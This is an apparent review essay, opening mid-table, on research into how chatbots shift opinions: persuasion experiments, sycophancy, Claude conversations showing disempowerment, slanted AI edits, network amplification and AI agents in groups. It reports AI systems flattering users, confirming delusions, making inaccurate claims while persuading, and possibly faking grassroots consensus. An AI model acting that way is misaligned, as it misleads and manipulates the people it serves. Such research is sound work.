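| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The latent bias in GPT-4o's ordinary summaries had about half the effect of a deliberate liberal slant, and both effects were small. A randomly chosen reader of the ordinary summaries would hold a more liberal opinion than a randomly chosen Wikipedia reader about 54% of the time.

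When Shu and colleagues analysed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, the ordinary GPT-4o summaries had no significant effect on any group. Small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect, so the overall result is not very secure. The deliberately liberal summaries moved all three groups by about 0.2 points. The deliberately conservative summaries had a significant effect only on conservatives.

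The experiment also can't show whether GPT-4o or Wikipedia is closer to neutral. It shows that two accurate accounts of the same event can leave readers with different opinions, which matters if many people switch from one source to the other.

A chatbot without an assigned position can also shift opinions in conversation. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had people in the United Kingdom talk aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The 616 participants included a control group who only recorded their own views. Some versions of the chatbot had instructions to hold one of the two positions, and each moved people toward its side, though the pro-feminist version moved them further. The version with no assigned position also moved people toward the pro-feminist side.

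Frantzi and colleagues attribute this to tendencies the model acquired in training. Normative influence could also have contributed, because support for feminism is widely seen as the respectable position, and people may drift toward a respectable answer after discussing the subject with anyone. A comparison with human conversation partners who took no side would help separate the two explanations.

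Opinions probably move most when people know little about the subject. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment in which slanted AI search answers strongly affected attitudes to ranked-choice voting, a system where voters put candidates in order of preference. The effect was weaker on people who had come across the system before.

### Arguing with a chatbot

In most persuasion experiments, researchers instruct the chatbot to persuade people of an assigned position. The largest of these experiments, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model for about nine minutes, then rated their agreement again. The researchers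 compared these final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

The average version of the chatbot moved people 9.4 points. Conversation mattered, since talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. Hackenburg and colleagues then varied the models and their instructions to see what else made a difference:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (points out of 100) |
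|---|---|
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |
| Ten times more computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o with different later training | 3.5 |

The small gain from tailoring is surprising, given how often people worry about personalised propaganda. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could worked better than having it appeal to people's moral values or use deep canvassing, in which campaigners ask people about their experiences and listen sympathetically.

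Chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points in persuasion. But models that made more claims tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors themselves don't seem to have helped, because telling a model to fabricate information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

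A later experiment gives stronger evidence that quantity matters. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including elite debaters. The debaters, four of whom were world champions, chose the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them.

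| Human persuaders | Their effect (points out of 100) | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional charity canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI wrote about 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from 37 to 12, and the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

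This looks like informational influence, since people moved further when they received more apparent evidence. But they were poor judges of that evidence. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people suspected their partner of lying (a correlation of 0.05). Hackenburg and colleagues can't tell whether each claim persuades a little, whether more claims raise the chance that one of them is convincing, or whether people just take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. In the last case, the number of arguments would work rather like the number of people in Asch's majority.

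People can also move toward a chatbot's side when they only want information or advice. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) gave 299 Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them about any bias. In one task, participants discussed obscure subjects, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. About 81% opened by asking what the subject was, as they might with a search engine. On subjects that conservatives usually favour, Democrats who used the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a more conservative shift as those who used the neutral one.

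Participants also played the role of a mayor dividing a city's money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They showed the chatbot their plan, discussed it and made a final decision. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot raised education's share by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6.

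Noticing the bias did not protect people from it, much as warnings did not protect users of slanted writing assistants. Participants who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less, but Fisher and colleagues did not assign that knowledge at random, so it may not be the reason. The study also used obscure topics and an imaginary budget, and views on well-known politicians are probably harder to shift. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her.

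### What people believe and what they would post

Most of these experiments measure opinion with a rating that only the researchers see. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) also asked what people would say in public. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a chatbot that argued for or against it.

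In the first study, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 when it promoted the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 when it argued against it. Ordinary GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions. When the researchers told it to use only accurate information, it still lowered belief by 11 points when arguing against the theory but raised belief by only 4.6 when promoting it, partly because it often stopped promoting the theory. It could still mislead people with true statements, for example by stressing suspicious details and leaving out their context.

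In the fourth study, 1,272 participants wrote an imaginary social media post about the theory before the conversation and another afterwards, and rated how likely they would be to share each one. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually argued for their assigned side, and on average they moved belief by about 20 points in either direction. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them.

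After debunking, the share of people who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would publish one against it rose by 22.2. After Claude, Gemini or Grok promoted the theory, the share who would publish a supporting post rose by only 4 to 9 points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. Many people had apparently become more convinced of the theory without becoming more willing to post in support of it.

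Debunking also changed posts more than promotion did among people whose beliefs had not moved toward the chatbot's side. Some of them may have censored themselves because the chatbot had shown them how weak the theory would look to others. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful in public because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. This explanation would fit Kuran's account of preference falsification. It also implies that the result depends on the audience, so promotion might change posts more than debunking does in an online group where most members accept the theory.

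Costello and colleagues argue that participants were not simply trying to please them, because this would have affected beliefs and posts equally. But a desire to please could have affected the two differently, since moving a slider is easier and less embarrassing than writing a post in support of a disreputable theory. The posts were also hypothetical, because the researchers did not want to spread conspiracy theories.

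In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found a different gap between opinion and expression when people could sign real petitions. Their two studies involved 14,779 adults in the United Kingdom and eight petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. Participants signed by entering their name and email address on a separate website. Compared with a chat about a neutral subject, persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second. Yet support for the petitions rose by only 0.15 standard deviations in the second study.

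Giving people information about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get them to sign the petition. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the increase in signing came mainly from people who already did. The chatbot therefore seems to have led many signers to express publicly what they already believed. Others may have signed because refusing felt awkward after several minutes of agreeing. One of the more successful strategies was to start with small commitments and build up to larger ones.

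Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing. This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because the second study compared only eight strategies, all of which raised signing by 16 to 24 points. The contrast between supporters and non-supporters is more informative.

### Sincerity and decay

Participants in persuasion experiments can usually tell which side the chatbot is arguing for, and some may change their answer to be helpful when researchers ask for their opinion again. A shift of that kind should not last for months.

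Part of the effect lasts. In the experiment with 707 issues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again after five to ten months. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero.

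The remaining 1.9 points are good evidence that some people changed their minds. The other 11 points may reflect sincere opinions that faded or answers given to oblige the researchers. Another experiment in the same paper found a similar pattern in behaviour. AI increased the share of a £1 bonus that people gave to Save the Children by 21.3 percentage points, but had no detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

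*AI's hidden bias*, an AlphaGalileo press release about the experiment with historical summaries, suggests that modest effects could compound with frequent use. Suppose one conversation moves someone 10 points, 40% of the shift remains a month later, and they have a similar conversation every month. The shift would be 10 points after the first conversation, 14 after the second and 15.6 after the third, and would level off at about 17. This assumes that every conversation is as persuasive as the first, which is unlikely once someone has heard the main arguments. These experiments did not repeat the conversations over many months, so they can't confirm or rule out such a build-up.

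A more serious problem is that participants were paid to discuss politics, and few people may choose to spend nine minutes arguing with a chatbot about housing policy. Those who sign up for such studies may also be unusually open to persuasion. Participants in the largest experiment did, however, continue for seven exchanges on average, although they could have stopped after two and still been paid. The figures therefore show what happens when people engage with a chatbot, but provide little evidence of how often they will.

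### Chatbots that agree with their users

Outside experiments, a chatbot may be more likely to agree with its users than to argue with them. Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) explains that it comes partly from how developers use human feedback. Developers show people different answers to the same question and ask which they prefer. They train a second model, called a preference model, to predict these choices, and then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly.

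Suppose raters prefer the more agreeable of two otherwise equal answers 55% of the time. The preference model learns to score agreeable answers slightly higher. A chatbot trained to maximise that score may then agree with its users far more than 55% of the time, because agreeing scores higher whenever the answers are otherwise equal. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. Among other faults, the updated model fuelled users' anger.

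In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, including how to invest money, how much to give a stranger and which public policies to support. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or did not, before making their final choice. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the AI to harden people's views.

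The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it drew people away from that leaning. The measure was the gap between the final choices of people who initially leaned in opposite directions. For example, if those inclined to be generous give $6 on average and the others give $2, the gap is $4. Chatting with the AI reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations on average.

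Conlon and Schwardmann think the chatbot raised enough points people had not considered to outweigh the effect of its flattery. In tasks with a correct answer, it improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. A more sycophantic version reduced the gap less, as this explanation predicts, but it did not make people more extreme than those who had no chat.

A smaller gap does not always mean that people are thinking more independently, because their choices will also become more alike if they all consult the same chatbot and move toward the answer it usually gives. In tasks with a correct answer, the gain in accuracy suggests that people learned something, but accuracy cannot be measured in matters of taste or morality, where the result could partly reflect conformity to the AI.

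Other experiments give more reason for concern. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule. An ordinary chatbot made them more confident without bringing them closer to the rule. For example, if the rule is "any three rising numbers" and someone guesses "even numbers that rise by two", a helpful chatbot offers 6, 8, 10 and then 20, 22, 24. Both sequences fit the guess, so the person becomes surer of it, but they also fit the real rule and can't reveal the mistake. The sequence 1, 2, 3 would reveal it, because it fits the rule but not the guess.

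*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two studies, with a total of 1,604 participants, about personal conflicts. In one, people described a real quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Those whose chatbot endorsed their behaviour were less willing to repair the relationship than those whose chatbot did not.

The findings can be reconciled. The study of quarrels compared an agreeable chatbot with a less agreeable one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann also compared an agreeable chatbot with no chatbot. Agreement can move people toward their original view, while the information that accompanies it can move them away, so the net effect depends on how much new information there is. A chatbot can supply facts that a user making an investment decision lacks, but nearly all its information about a quarrel comes from one of the two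 people involved.

Frantzi and colleagues found that sycophancy was not associated with opinion change in their spoken conversations, although it affected how people experienced them. But nearly all of the conversations were sycophantic, so there were few others to compare them with. The experiment on ranked-choice voting is a better test because it randomly assigned a neutral or sycophantic tone. The sycophantic tone affected attitudes separately from the slant of the information, but less than the slant did.

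A chatbot's position can also change during a conversation. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured shifts in both people's opinions and the chatbot's position. The 266 participants either read a single AI statement on a controversial topic or debated the topic with a chatbot that had its own position. People's opinions barely moved, while the chatbot's position shifted substantially toward theirs. Both moved more when the chatbot had personal information about the participant. Shifts were most likely after participants told a personal story.

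Participants in Jiang and colleagues' study hardly changed their opinions, whereas chatbots shifted opinions by about 9 points in the largest persuasion experiment. Those chatbots were told to persuade, and a chatbot that keeps conceding points is unlikely to be convincing. Jiang and colleagues also had participants write down their opinions beforehand, which may have made them harder to sway.

A chatbot that gives in to its user can mislead them even when nobody changes their mind. Someone who debates a policy with a chatbot for ten minutes and sees it start to agree may think they have persuaded an independent judge. If the chatbot has only adapted to them, its agreement adds no evidence for their opinion. Jiang and colleagues warn that people may overestimate such a chatbot's neutrality.

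### Feedback loops and deference

People can also bias an AI system, which then biases other people. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed this in experiments published in Nature Human Behaviour in December 2024. Participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy on average, and they leaned slightly toward sad. An AI system trained on their answers leaned further toward sad. New participants who saw the system's judgments became more likely to call the faces sad, even in answers they gave before seeing its judgment of the same faces. Groups with only people did not amplify the bias in this way.

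Training can amplify a small bias. Suppose people call 53 of 100 ambiguous groups sad, and the system can't tell these groups apart. It will match the most answers by calling all 100 sad. The participants who later saw its judgments had little reason to seek its approval, and their own first answers changed, so this looks more like conversion than compliance. However, judging faces is very different from forming political opinions, and people have more reasons to resist a chatbot's views on abortion than its judgments of faces.

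Laboratory studies can't show how often people defer to chatbots in daily life. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. AI models classified the conversations so that the researchers did not have to read private messages. The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgments that are not true to their own values, or act against those values. They looked both for conversations that might lead to this and for signs that it had happened:

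| Area | What might lead to disempowerment | Example of a severe case | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI distorts the user's picture of the world | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user leaves moral judgments to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | None found |
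| Actions | The user leaves important personal decisions to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 0.018% |

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

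The distortion often came from Claude confirming what users already believed and wanted confirmed, and seldom from invented facts. Some thought that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Others repeatedly asked whether a partner was manipulative and accepted Claude's verdict.

Sharma and colleagues call it "authority projection" when users treat the AI as superior to themselves. Most of these users saw Claude as an expert or mentor. A smaller number called it "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions or told it "you know better than me". Signs of disempowerment were more common when users deferred in this way. The researchers found role-play among these conversations, so some of these users may only have been playing a role.

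Some users asked Claude to write messages to partners or relatives, sent them and regretted it. Some of them later wrote, "It wasn't me." Using Claude's messages had changed what they said but apparently not what they felt, even though nobody had pressured them.

These conversations avoid some weaknesses of the experiments, because nobody paid the users or told them what to discuss. But the researchers saw only single conversations and had no comparison group, so they can't tell whether someone would have sent an equally regrettable message without Claude. They probably also missed many cases, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may not return to say so. The classifications are also approximate. More than 95% fell within one level of a human rating, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

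Users often like this kind of help. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. If developers train chatbots on such preferences, users' deference today could make the next version more likely to make decisions for people.

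## From individual users to public opinion

A chatbot that moves one person's opinion by two points out of 100 changes very little. If it moves a million people two points in the same direction, their average opinion moves two points, which could decide a close referendum. If it moves half of them two points one way and half two points the other, the average stays the same. The effect on public opinion depends on whether individual opinions move in the same direction. It also depends on what happens when people read and answer one another.

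Some shifts in the opinions users express probably cancel out. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) reports that AI-assisted replies lean toward the post they answer and away from the writer's usual position. Liberals then sound more conservative when they answer conservative posts, and vice versa, so the overall balance may hardly change. A slant from a model's training is less likely to cancel out, because it reaches everyone who uses the model.

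AI can also change what people think the majority believes, even if nobody's own views change. People already misjudge this. In KJZZ's *Is America really that polarized?* (2026), the psychologist Kristin Laurin says that Americans greatly overestimate how polarised they are, partly because they avoid talking about politics for fear of conflict.

### Slanted edits

For more than two years, LinkedIn offered users an AI tool for improving their posts, but it dropped the tool in 2026. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools alter the opinions in a post as well as its style. The researchers gave human-written texts on 13 contested topics to nine language models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemma. They told the models to turn arguments into posts or improve existing posts while preserving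 the writer's voice and meaning.

Software then scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with texts that people had labelled as for or against. The bias of an edit is the new score minus the old one. If a post scores 0.70 before editing and 0.76 afterwards, the bias is 0.06. The main analysis left out edits that moved a post from one side to the other, since a writer would probably reject those.

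When Gemma improved posts from Twitter, it slanted them by a statistically significant amount on every topic, toward "in favour" on all except atheism. The other models showed similar patterns, with a few exceptions. The models also tended to favour gun control and marijuana legalisation and to oppose the death penalty, according to *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, a summary of the research (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026).

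A model's answers to direct questions only roughly predicted how it edited posts (a correlation of 0.41). For example, the models' answers were favourable to atheism, but their edits tended to make posts less favourable to it. A test that uses only direct questions would miss this difference.

The slant is not always partisan. The Twitter topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and a model whose edits favour both may only be softening insults. But when Tsirtsis and colleagues added conservative viewpoints to the instructions, the slant in favour of abortion weakened or reversed, so political content does affect the scores. They did not ask human readers to rate the edited posts, or writers to decide whether to accept them. Writers might well accept most of them, since the writers in Röttger and colleagues' study seldom changed the AI's paragraphs.

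### How a network could amplify a slant

Tsirtsis and colleagues then asked what would happen if such edits continued while people influenced one another. They adapted a model from the 1990s by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, in which people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions they see around them:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion at step t, from 0 to 1, and xᵢ(0) is their original opinion. The stubbornness λᵢ is the weight they keep giving to that original opinion. Wᵢⱼ is the share of i's attention that goes to person j, and f is the AI's edit, which turns j's opinion into the one that others see. Without AI, f changes nothing. The simplest slanted edit is

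f(x) = m x + (1 − m) ν

The AI moves every post toward its neutral point, ν, and moves it further when m is smaller. Mathematically, this is like giving everyone an extra neighbour whose opinion is always ν.

Suppose four users follow one another, and each pays equal attention to the other three. Their original opinions of a policy are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, an average of 0.4, so the group leans against it. All four have a stubbornness of 0.2. The AI has m = 0.9 and ν = 0.8, so a post at 0.3 becomes 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.35. The first user sees the others' opinions as 0.35, 0.44 and 0.71, which average 0.50, and moves to 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.44. Without the AI, this user would have moved to 0.41.

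Editing the four original posts once raises their average by 0.04. But the users then write new posts from opinions that have already shifted, and the AI edits those too. The group's average opinion rises from 0.400 to 0.432, then 0.455 and 0.472, and levels off at 0.514. The group now leans slightly in favour of the policy, although the AI never makes a large change to any post. Other assumptions give different results:

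| Situation | Long-run average opinion | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.400 | 0 |
| AI edits every post, stubbornness 0.2 | 0.514 | +0.114 |
| AI edits every post, stubbornness 0.5 | 0.436 | +0.036 |
| AI edits every post, stubbornness 0.8 | 0.410 | +0.010 |
| Stubbornness 0.2, neutral point equal to the group's average (0.4) | 0.400 | 0 |
| Stubbornness 0.2, two users' AI has a neutral point of 0.8 and the other two users' AI has one of 0 | 0.400 | 0 |

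When everyone is equally stubborn and each person gives and receives the same total influence, Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that

long-run change = (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)] × one-off change

In the example, the one-off change from a single round of editing is 0.04. The network amplifies this change when m(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which for this AI means a stubbornness below about 0.47. More stubborn groups still shift their opinions, but by less than the one-off change.

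The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links, with edits modelled on Gemma's. When 60% of users let the AI edit their posts about abortion, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off change. The shift was largest when the population was almost evenly divided and the AI favoured the smaller side.

The figure of 8.9 is the top of a range, and it probably requires very impressionable users. In the formula above, the multiplier stays below (1 − λ)/λ, which is 2.3 for a stubbornness of 0.3 and 9 for a stubbornness of 0.1. Real people may be much more stubborn than that. In an experiment in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), participants stated their opinions on three topics and read three messages from their peers about each. The overall distribution of opinions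 barely changed, though people moved slightly toward more balanced positions. Friends may have more influence over several years than three messages have in one sitting.

The model also gives each person a single opinion, so it cannot represent the difference between compliance and conversion. Everyone in it keeps posting, whereas in a spiral of silence people whose view seems to be losing would stop. Its network never changes, although people choose whom to listen to. In *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) let 557 participants discuss controversial topics over several rounds and move freely between groups. Some received AI suggestions based on their own position, and others received suggestions that took account of their group's views. This small difference affected how the groups formed.

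### Simulated publics

Some researchers use language models to play members of the public, which is cheaper than recruiting thousands of people. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes one such simulation and presents its results as hypotheses to test on people. The simulation measured how much AI influenced opinions, but not in which direction.

According to *DEBATE* (2025), groups of language models role-playing specific people converge much more strongly than groups of real people do, although further training brings them closer to human behaviour. A simulated public may therefore appear to reach a consensus that real people would not.

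The design of a simulation can also determine its result. UnHerd (2026) criticises a Financial Times analysis by the columnist John Burn-Murdoch, who argued that chatbots pull opinion toward the centre. Burn-Murdoch ran political discussions between chatbots and simulated users, then calculated each user's new opinion as a weighted average of the old one (80%) and the chatbot's answer (20%). If a user starts at 90 out of 100 and the chatbot answers at 50, the formula gives 82 whatever the chatbot says to support its answer. The simulation can show which positions chatbots take, but it assumes that people move toward those positions.

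### One line of instructions

A platform can change the slant of its AI's output without training a new model. X, formerly Twitter, has a feature called "Explain this post", in which the AI model Grok adds context to other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated the feature from X's published instructions and tested it on 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against. Grok produced 1,170 statements of context, and another model, GPT-5.4, classified which side each one supported.

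Grok supported posts in favour of abortion rights in 35% of its statements and opposed them in 10%. It supported posts against abortion rights in most of its statements and opposed them in 4%. The researchers estimated that Grok was 24 percentage points more likely to support a post against abortion rights than one in favour.

The researchers then removed X's four guidelines one at a time. The guideline for Grok to provide truthful insights while "challenging mainstream narratives" widened the gap by 20 points, and without it the remaining difference was not statistically significant. A guideline to include only context and background made the statements more neutral, while one about citing scientific studies made them less neutral.

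GPT-5.4 may have misclassified some statements, but it classified the results both with and without each guideline, so its errors are unlikely to explain the change. The audit is good evidence that a platform can alter the context its users see by changing a sentence. However, it covered only posts from 2016 on one subject, and because no readers took part, it provides no evidence of how far such a change would move users' opinions.

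### Groups of people and AI agents

AI agents can also join a group and help decide how its members talk about something. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied this with a tangram figure, which is made of geometric pieces and has no correct description. In each of 40 rounds, a group's 24 members split into random pairs. Both members of a pair described the shape in one English sentence, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more money when the sentences matched. They knew some partners might be AI agents, but not how many.

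The agents all ran on the same version of Qwen, a Chinese model. The researchers measured final agreement by the average similarity between members' last descriptions:

| AI agents in the group | People | Agents | Final agreement | Difference from the all-human group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 | |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.75 | +8% |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.53 | −23% |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.59 | −15% |
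| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 | +4% |

A few agents helped people agree, while a larger minority disrupted agreement. When agents were a large majority, people agreed again, using the agents' wording. The group with three agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical".

Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the agents' similarity to one another. Because the agents shared a model, they described the shape in much the same way from the first round and changed their descriptions less than people did. Three agents were too few to shift the group toward their wording, and they seem to have adapted to the people. Eight agents formed a rival cluster that neither adopted the people's wording nor got the people to adopt theirs. With 18 agents, people scored higher by describing triangles.

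With 24 members to a group, these numbers work out to one group for each proportion. Luck affects how quickly a group settles on a convention, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. The dip in the middle has some support, because the researchers ran more groups with eight agents. Telling the agents to imitate their partners did not improve agreement by a statistically significant amount, and telling them to keep their own wording made it 10% worse. Agreement rose to 0.725 when the researchers used a weaker version of Qwen that was less consistent from round to round.

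After the game, people reviewed nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner was human or AI, and rated how willing they would be to adopt that partner's description. On a five-point scale, they were about half a point less willing when they thought the partner was an AI. They were more willing when the description was close to what the whole group was saying.

In the group with 18 agents, people were instead more willing to adopt descriptions from partners they thought were AI. Chen and colleagues conclude that people resist such partners at first and gradually give in to pressure to conform. However, this result comes from six people, and the conclusion is based on a comparison between different groups. The evidence would be stronger if it showed resistance fading in the same people.

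People also agreed less with their group's final description when more of its members were agents, even though they were using it. The players had a financial reason to match their partners and were not going against any belief about the shape, so this differs from compliance, though it looks similar. A driver who moves to a country where people drive on the left adapts in the same way. Political opinions are different because people can think the majority is wrong.

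### Apparent majorities

Two experiments tested whether people adjust their political statements to a small group. According to Dolan's *People shift their political opinions to match the room* (2026), participants joined group chats with AI agents that played their co-workers. The researchers randomly set each chat to lean liberal or conservative. People in conservative-leaning chats expressed more conservative positions than those in liberal-leaning ones, even after the researchers accounted for participants' own politics. *Chat de groupe* (Actu Alt Plus, 2026) reports 360 American participants.

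In a small chat, unlike on a public platform, other people notice when someone says nothing, and colleagues expect to meet again. Someone who would scroll past an argument on X may therefore feel obliged to answer in a work chat, and the easiest answer is a milder version of what everyone else is saying. Because the agents stood in for human co-workers, the experiments are better evidence of group pressure than of any special influence of AI. The difference between the chats shows that the group affected what people said, but people may also have found some of their co-workers' arguments convincing.

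The same technique could create a false majority outside the laboratory. Suppose 1,000 people each post one comment about a policy, 400 in favour and 600 against. Someone who wants the policy to look popular needs 201 fake accounts that post once each, or 41 that post five times each. Readers who count comments would see a majority in favour. If real people adjusted their comments to match, the majority would look even larger, and those comments would come from genuine accounts.

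Chen and colleagues cite a 2026 warning in *Science* by Schroeder and colleagues that coordinated "swarms" of AI accounts could imitate a grassroots consensus and steer public debate. The danger is plausible because language models can word every message differently, which removes one of the clues that made Lee and Lee's participants suspect that agents were working together. If people resist partners they recognise as AI, operators also have a good reason to hide that the accounts are AI.

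But this is only a warning about what could happen. The group-chat experiments measured statements in staged conversations, and Chen and colleagues measured descriptions of a shape, so neither tested whether hidden AI accounts change opinions on a real platform. The description game also suggests that such a campaign could struggle, because agents that made up a third of the group divided it without winning it over. Strangers online may also have little power to silence people, because perceived support is only weakly related to people's willingness to speak.

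A false consensus can also form without an organiser. The agents in the description game formed a bloc because they ran on the same model, although nobody had told them to work together. If many people let one assistant write their comments on a policy, those comments could look like a coordinated campaign even if every person were sincere.

### Similar wording and similar beliefs

Researchers use "homogenization" for the process by which people's writing or ideas become more alike. Much of the evidence about whole populations measures something simpler, which is how much text AI has helped to produce. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026), in *Technohybridism*, collect several estimates:

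| What researchers measured | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts processed with AI | 2024 | At least 13.5% of abstracts |
| Peer reviews for AI conferences | 2023–2024 | AI may have substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text |
| United Nations press releases | Late 2024 | AI assisted with about 14% of the text |
| Corporate press releases | Late 2024 | AI assisted with up to 24% of the text |
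| Words typical of AI in unscripted speech | Since the release of ChatGPT | More frequent than before |

These estimates are about two years old, and the shares may well be higher today. They come from occupations where people write a lot of formal English, so they are weak evidence of how most people discuss politics. The result about speech is the most relevant to everyday opinion, since people were choosing the words themselves. In the same study, brief exposure to a chatbot's word choices led people to adopt them, which makes it less likely that the words were becoming fashionable for other reasons.

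Direct evidence of growing similarity comes mostly from single-session experiments. In one that Liapis and Panagopoulos cite, Doshi and Hauser found that access to AI ideas made individual stories seem more creative but made them more similar to one another. A good suggestion could help each writer who received it, but people reading the whole collection saw it repeatedly. Padmakumar and He found less diversity across writers who used a model trained to follow instructions, and Agarwal and colleagues found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward Western styles.

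Similar wording does not imply similar belief. If two people use the same assistant to write about a tax, one for it and one against, their texts may open with the same phrase and have the same structure. A measure of style would show that their writing had become more alike, although neither had changed their mind. Liapis and Panagopoulos therefore argue that evidence of changes in vocabulary does not establish changes in concepts.

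The description game is a small example of how AI agents can influence a group's words and its ideas to different degrees. Chen and colleagues scored the agents' influence on the group's final words and on its underlying ideas, adjusting for the number of agents. When agents made up a third of the group, their influence on the words was greater than expected from their numbers, but their influence on the ideas was weaker. Their influence on the ideas exceeded their influence on the words only when they made up at least half the group.

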